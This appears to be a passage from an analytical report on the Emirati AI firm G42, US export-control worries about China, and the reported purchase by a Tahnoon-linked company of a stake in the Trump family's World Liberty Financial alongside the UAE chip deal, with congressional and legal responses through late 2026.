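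The Financial Times added that it was unclear whether G42 knew the Chinese military would use the technology, and that the UAE may not have broken any law. Software of this kind can have civilian uses, so a sale to Huawei need not have looked like an arms deal. In January 2024, nearly two years before the Financial Times published the allegation, G42 denied any connection with China's military industry. That denial was broad enough to cover the transfer.

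If the intelligence was right, it helps explain why officials pressed G42 so hard in 2023. It does not show that the company broke its promises, because the reported transfer came before Estevez's ultimatum. Retellings tend to miss that distinction. A few days after the story, FDD (2025), a policy brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, described the technology as "components" for targeting and flight systems, a word that suggests weapons parts more than "software" does.

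*American National Security FOR SALE*, a 2026 report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats that is mainly about the Trump family's crypto business, changed the press accounts more. It cites the Financial Times on the missiles, the New York Times on Huawei and BGI, and Bloomberg on G42's Chinese investments. As with Gallagher's letter, the footnotes show the influence of the press. But the report says intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology" to improve Chinese missiles, while the Financial Times had attributed the technology to the UAE. The difference matters because passing on American technology could have broken export rules. The report also leaves out the doubt about what G42 knew.

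The missile story had no visible effect on the administration's decisions. In November 2025, less than a month after it appeared, the Commerce Department authorised the sale of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 under that year's chip agreement. According to Gamie, on 10 July 2026 the department moved the UAE into a group of countries that can receive such chips without individual licences. The Journal's investigation came too late to affect that decision.

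### Did G42 change sides?

Most of these facts fit the view that American pressure worked. G42 wanted American chips more than it wanted Chinese partners, so it chose the chips when Washington made it choose. It sold its stakes in ByteDance, Honor and xFusion, removed Huawei's equipment and let Microsoft supervise how it used the new systems. According to press reports cited by CSIS, the Microsoft deal also banned G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. An Emirati strategist told CSIS, "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S."

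Other officials in the same interviews sounded less committed. One called a complete break with China "anathema" to Emirati policymakers, and the UAE's conduct outside G42 supports that. In February 2024, two months after Xiao's announcement, the state telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei covering data centres. According to CSIS, e& owned 40% of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. That July, the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang. A former senior US official told Middle East Eye, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US."

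The best evidence for hedging involves Tahnoon directly. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon oversees. The CSIS researchers thought this looked more like a reorganisation than a real divestment. The transfer did remove the holdings from the company that wanted chips, which may have been all that Washington required. But Tahnoon had influence over them before and after, so the transfer reveals little about whether he had given up on China.

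G42 seems to have changed its suppliers, and the UAE seems to be hedging. A government can sensibly buy its AI chips from one power while it trades and trains with the other. Emirati officials told CSIS they were willing to separate from China in AI mainly because they thought American technology was better. If that is their main reason, their commitment could weaken should China catch up.

Removing Huawei's equipment also does not determine who uses the American chips. Customers in China and elsewhere can rent computing power in Abu Dhabi remotely. G42 says that it checks its customers closely, especially those training the most advanced models, but the CSIS researchers could not judge from the documents it showed them whether its controls would stop a determined government. Xiao had described a similar weakness in November 2023, when he said that G42 lost control of data and models once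 its clients had them.

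## The reporting on the Trump family's crypto company and the chip deal

While officials in Washington argued over whether G42 would keep American chips out of Chinese hands, a company that Tahnoon backed agreed to pay the incoming president's family for a share of World Liberty Financial. Donald Trump and his sons had launched the crypto company in the autumn of 2024 with the property developer Steve Witkoff and his sons. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal broke the main stories. Critics drew on them to accuse Tahnoon of buying his country's access to chips by enriching the president, though the Times itself did not go that far.

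### From the stake to the chips

Trump named Witkoff his Middle East envoy a week after winning the 2024 election. Witkoff soon travelled to the UAE for a crypto conference and met Tahnoon, according to Senate Banking Democrats, who drew on the Journal's reporting. About a week after the trip, two companies called Aryam Investment 1 appeared, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, Eric Trump signed a contract to sell Aryam 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

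The buyers owed half of that upfront. Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) says that, of this first $250 million, $187 million was for Trump family entities, at least $31 million was for entities linked to the Witkoffs, and $31 million was for an entity tied to the other co-founders, Zak Folkman and Chase Herro. Those sums add up to nearly the whole instalment, so little of it can have stayed in the company. The other half fell due on 15 July 2025, and the Journal could not determine who received it.

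Tahnoon visited the White House in March 2025 and told Trump that the UAE planned to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute think tank, Soliman (2025) reports that Tahnoon also met the commerce secretary and discussed access to American semiconductors with the treasury secretary. Shortly after Tahnoon left, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments cleared G42's stake in Cerebras, an American AI chip company.

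That same month, World Liberty launched USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, in this case one dollar. On 1 May, at a conference in Dubai, Witkoff's son Zach announced that MGX would use USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. MGX was buying a share of Binance, though some reports, including The Decoder's *UAE poured billions into Trump-linked crypto firm as U.S. weighed chip deal* and Democracy Now!'s *UAE Chips Deal Linked to $2B Investment in Trump Family Cryptocurrency Firm* (2025), described the deal as a $2 billion investment in World Liberty. World Liberty gained because a stablecoin issuer can keep the interest on the dollars backing its tokens until somebody cashes the tokens in. Binance still held the tokens in July, when Bloomberg estimated that a 4% return would bring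 in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family.

The chip agreement came two weeks after the Dubai announcement. On 13 May the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips the UAE could buy. The next day, news emerged of a preliminary agreement for 500,000 chips a year over five years, with 100,000 a year going to G42. The agreement also included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Senate Banking Democrats got these numbers from Reuters, which cited unnamed sources. Three weeks later, Reuters reported that the campus deal was far from final.

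Much of the later coverage treated this outline as a completed sale. Democracy Now! said the administration had "approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips". But the first authorisation for G42 that Senate Democrats list came in November 2025, six months after the outline, and covered 35,000 chips, about a third of what the outline would have given the company in a single year. Business Standard's *A tale of two deals*, a summary of the Times's investigation, said most of the chips would go to G42, while Reuters reported that the company's share would be one-fifth.

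### What the Times and the Journal revealed

The Binance investment and the chip agreement were both public by mid-May 2025. On 15 September, the Times added an account of the people involved in both. It reported that Steve Witkoff had argued for giving the UAE access to chips while his family's company was securing the $2 billion investment, despite an ethics rule against officials working on matters that could benefit them or their relatives. Some of the administration's staff were uneasy about this. The newspaper also found that Fiacc Larkin, a senior G42 executive, was advising World Liberty. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, noted in her commentary on the investigation that Witkoff was close to Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel.

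The Times wrote that there was "no evidence that one deal was explicitly offered in return for the other", though it called the coincidence of the two deals "extraordinary". The statement about evidence also appears in World Trade Scanner's repost of the article, *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*.

The January stake was still secret, which distorted the reporting. In May 2025 Fortune asked Eric Trump whether G42 had backed World Liberty. He would not discuss who the investors were, but said "we've got some pretty meaningful investors". In June, Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Crypto Project Gets $100 Million From UAE Based Fund* (2025) reported that a little-known fund called Aqua 1 would become the project's largest individual investor by buying $100 million of tokens. Five months earlier, Aryam had agreed to pay five times that amount for shares.

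The Journal published its investigation on 31 January 2026, relying on company documents and people familiar with the deal. The documents gave it firmer support than the stories about G42 and China had. Political Wire's *‘Spy Sheikh’ Bought Secret Stake in Trump Company* (2026) quotes the investigation's opening, in which "lieutenants to an Abu Dhabi royal" secretly sign the contract. *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto company* (Weiss, 2026), in Fortune, reports that the two men who signed for the buyers also held senior posts at G42. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and Edelman then joined World Liberty's board, so two top people from the firm that most wanted American chips were helping to oversee the president's family business.

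Tahnoon's fund was supplying the $2 billion for the Binance investment, and he had backed the purchase of nearly half the company that would earn interest on that money. If the shares carried an ordinary right to profits, some of the interest would have gone to him and his co-investors. That would have given him a commercial reason to choose USD1, though one that MGX's other backers might not have liked.

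In August 2026 the Journal reported a further stake, in the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank. Tahnoon and his co-investors held 49% through an entity called StringZ Holding RSC, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). The share is the same as in January, so the investors may have carried their position over to the new company. A few weeks before the Journal's report, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the part of the Treasury that licenses national banks, had given the bank preliminary approval. The link to government is more direct than in the chip deal, because the company itself is asking the president's administration for a licence.

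### What the company and the White House say

World Liberty has confirmed the January sale. Its spokesman, David Wachsman, told ABC News that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had "any involvement whatsoever" in it, and that any connection with the administration's chip decisions was "100% false". The company can vouch for its own side of the contract, but it can't know what Tahnoon hoped to gain or what officials had in mind when they discussed the chips. Wachsman also objected to critics holding a private company to a special standard "when raising capital". That phrase fits the sale poorly, because almost all of the first instalment went to the founders.

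The White House answered that Trump has no conflicts of interest because his assets are in a trust that his children manage. Bruggeman and Brennan (2026), in *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*, pointed out that a blind trust would normally have an independent trustee. In this case, one of the president's children signed the sale. The arrangement may keep Trump out of the decisions, but he can still benefit from them, and that benefit creates a conflict of interest.

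Witkoff's role is in dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* reports that, according to a person close to him, he was briefed on the G42 negotiations as envoy but took no part in them. The White House counsel, David Warrington, said Witkoff stays out of official matters that could affect his finances. The Times had reported that Witkoff argued in favour of the chips. He could have done that inside the government without negotiating with G42, so the Times and the person close to him may both be right, but Warrington's statement is much harder to reconcile with the Times's report.

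In November 2026 Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he co-owned World Liberty but knew nothing about its Emirati investors, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026) reported. His own spokespeople had been answering questions about those investors for nine months, so this can't have been literally true by then. He may not have known about the stake when his administration agreed to the chip deal in May 2025, but nobody has published evidence either way.

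### Did the money buy the chips?

The case for an exchange begins with Tahnoon's years of seeking advanced chips, which the Biden administration had rationed. His associates then paid the incoming president's family, and his fund became the first big customer of the family's stablecoin. Within four months of taking office, Trump agreed to let the UAE have three or four times as many chips as the old rule would have allowed. On this view, the payments explain why officials who distrusted G42 lost the argument.

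The order of events is consistent with a bribe, but it would have been much the same without one. Tahnoon had been pressing for chips long before World Liberty existed, and governments like to have agreements ready for visits such as Trump's to the UAE in May 2025. The January contract strengthens the case for a bribe in one respect, because it puts a large payment for the stake before any decision by the new administration. When only the Binance investment was known, the money and the chips seemed to arrive together.

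The price also suggests that the deal may have been about influence. Paying $500 million for 49% values the whole company at a little over $1 billion, at a time when, according to Weiss, its only product was a token. Two days after the Journal's article, Forbes ran one under a headline saying that the deal made no financial sense for the Emiratis. The investment looked better later. The Trump family made about $5 billion on paper when World Liberty's token began trading in 2025, and by August 2026 there was $4 billion of USD1 in circulation. But $2 billion of USD1's early growth came from MGX itself, and World Liberty's token lost more than 60% of its value in a single day in November 2026, as Raw Story's *'What in the world?'* (2026) reported. Most of what World Liberty had to sell in January 2025 was the Trump name, and the contract would have been the same whether an investor paid for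 that name to make money or to gain influence.

No message, witness or contract term made public so far shows that an official considered the stake when making the chip decision, or that anyone on Tahnoon's side asked for chips in return. Even the Senate Democrats, who have a political reason to press the charge, wrote only that events "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme.

A good rival explanation is that American policy was already heading this way. Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H100 chips to the UAE and helped draw up Microsoft's agreement with G42 before Trump returned to office, so ABC's statement that the Biden administration "declined" to supply the country is too simple. Trump withdrew the chip caps for every country they covered. The November 2025 authorisation included a Saudi company as well as G42, and a payment from Abu Dhabi doesn't explain the Saudi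 company's inclusion. If Trump wanted something in return, the UAE had also publicly offered $1.4 trillion in investment, 2,800 times the price of the stake.

This explanation accounts well for why there was an agreement, but less well for its size, given how much resistance there was inside the government. Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, told ABC that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, "but we've got no way to know that". The UAE would most likely have received a large number of chips from this administration anyway, though the stake may have affected how many and how soon. There was a conflict of interest either way, because a foreign official was negotiating with the US government while a company he backed owned almost half of the president's family business, and the public did not know.

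### Letters, a lawsuit and the promise of subpoenas

Congressional Democrats took up the Journal's story within days. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the deal "corruption, plain and simple" and asked for Witkoff and other officials to testify. On 4 February 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the US attorney in Delaware, where one of the Aryam companies is registered. Khanna took almost every detail of the payment from the Journal and cited the Times's 2023 article for the worries about G42 and China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). House Democrats also asked the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to investigate.

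Khanna argued that the Constitution's ban on foreign emoluments might apply. It forbids federal office-holders to accept payments or benefits from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" unless Congress agrees. This argument is more promising for critics than bribery because they wouldn't have to prove that Trump gave anything in return. But he was not in office on 16 January 2025. The second $250 million fell due six months into his presidency, but nobody has traced that half. A court would also have to decide whether the sale of shares in a family company counts as an emolument, and whether Tahnoon was buying for himself or for Abu Dhabi, which is as unclear here as it is with the rest of his money.

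In October 2026, a shareholder in Circle, the company behind the competing stablecoin USDC, took that argument to court, suing over more than $2 billion in UAE-linked deals, according to *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026). World Liberty replied that it follows all US laws. An investor in a competitor can at least claim to have lost money because of the deals, which members of Congress would struggle to do.

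The longest congressional document is the June 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, which lists ten decisions that helped the UAE after the stake purchase. They include the chip agreement, a $1.4 billion arms sale, the pardon of Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, and MGX's 15% share of TikTok's American business. The list is less damning than its length implies, because it leaves out any decisions that went against the UAE and because some of the ten, such as a faster review for trusted foreign investors, also benefited others. The Zhao pardon deserves more attention than most of them, since Binance had written the basic code for USD1 and accepted USD1 from MGX.

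None of this compelled anyone to testify. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers and could only ask the Republican leadership for hearings. House Democrats did introduce resolutions against arms sales to the UAE in May 2025, but that was before either newspaper's investigation appeared, and their concern was Emirati support for a militia in Sudan.

Democrats won the House on 3 November 2026, which gives them the power to demand documents and testimony from January. Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *‘Lawyer up’*, expected World Liberty to be their first target, with Tahnoon's stake of particular interest. On 18 November Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, sent letters to 12 people in Trump's circle. The letter to Eric Trump, which House Oversight Democrats (2026) released, orders him to preserve his records on World Liberty but doesn't mention Tahnoon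 or the UAE. A subpoena could establish who received the second instalment. It is less likely to reveal Tahnoon's intentions, because the people who know them are mostly in Abu Dhabi. Any bill the House passes in response would face Trump's veto.

### The Emirati case, and the partnership by late 2026

The UAE government seems to have left World Liberty to defend the stake publicly. G42 did not immediately respond to Fortune. The closest thing to an account from the buyers comes from an unnamed person familiar with the investment, who told the Journal that Tahnoon and a few co-investors had reviewed it for some months before completing it. World Liberty was about four months old when Eric Trump signed the contract, so a review that long would have begun close to its launch and perhaps before the election. That timing would make the purchase look more like a bet on a well-connected start-up,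 but it conflicts with the Senate Democrats' account, in which the deal came together after Trump won.

Supporters of the partnership defend the chip deal rather than the stake in World Liberty. Soliman, writing in April 2025 before either controversy, argued that the UAE offers money and energy that American AI companies need, and that bringing it into the American camp weakens China's position in the Gulf. MGX was then preparing to put $7 billion into Stargate, the US data centre project that OpenAI leads with partners. Soliman saw the security guarantees in Microsoft's deal with G42 as a model for Saudi Arabia and Qatar. His argument is serious and does not depend on World Liberty, but it is also open to serious objections. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told ABC that if China obtained these chips in quantity it could use them for cyberattacks and autonomous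 weapons.

The stories have not visibly slowed US-UAE cooperation. In February 2026, three weeks after the Journal revealed the stake, G42 announced its part in Pax Silica, a State Department programme to secure the AI supply chain, with a system for showing that American chips stay where they should. The UAE won its exemption from individual chip licences in July. On 15 November, with Democrats already promising subpoenas, it joined Israel, Qatar and other partners in signing the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement under Pax Silica to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. The declaration is a weaker commitment than a chip licence because it only sets out a "common understanding" and proposes working groups. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported new uncertainty over the region's AI plans that week, but attributed it to a scandal at Nvidia.
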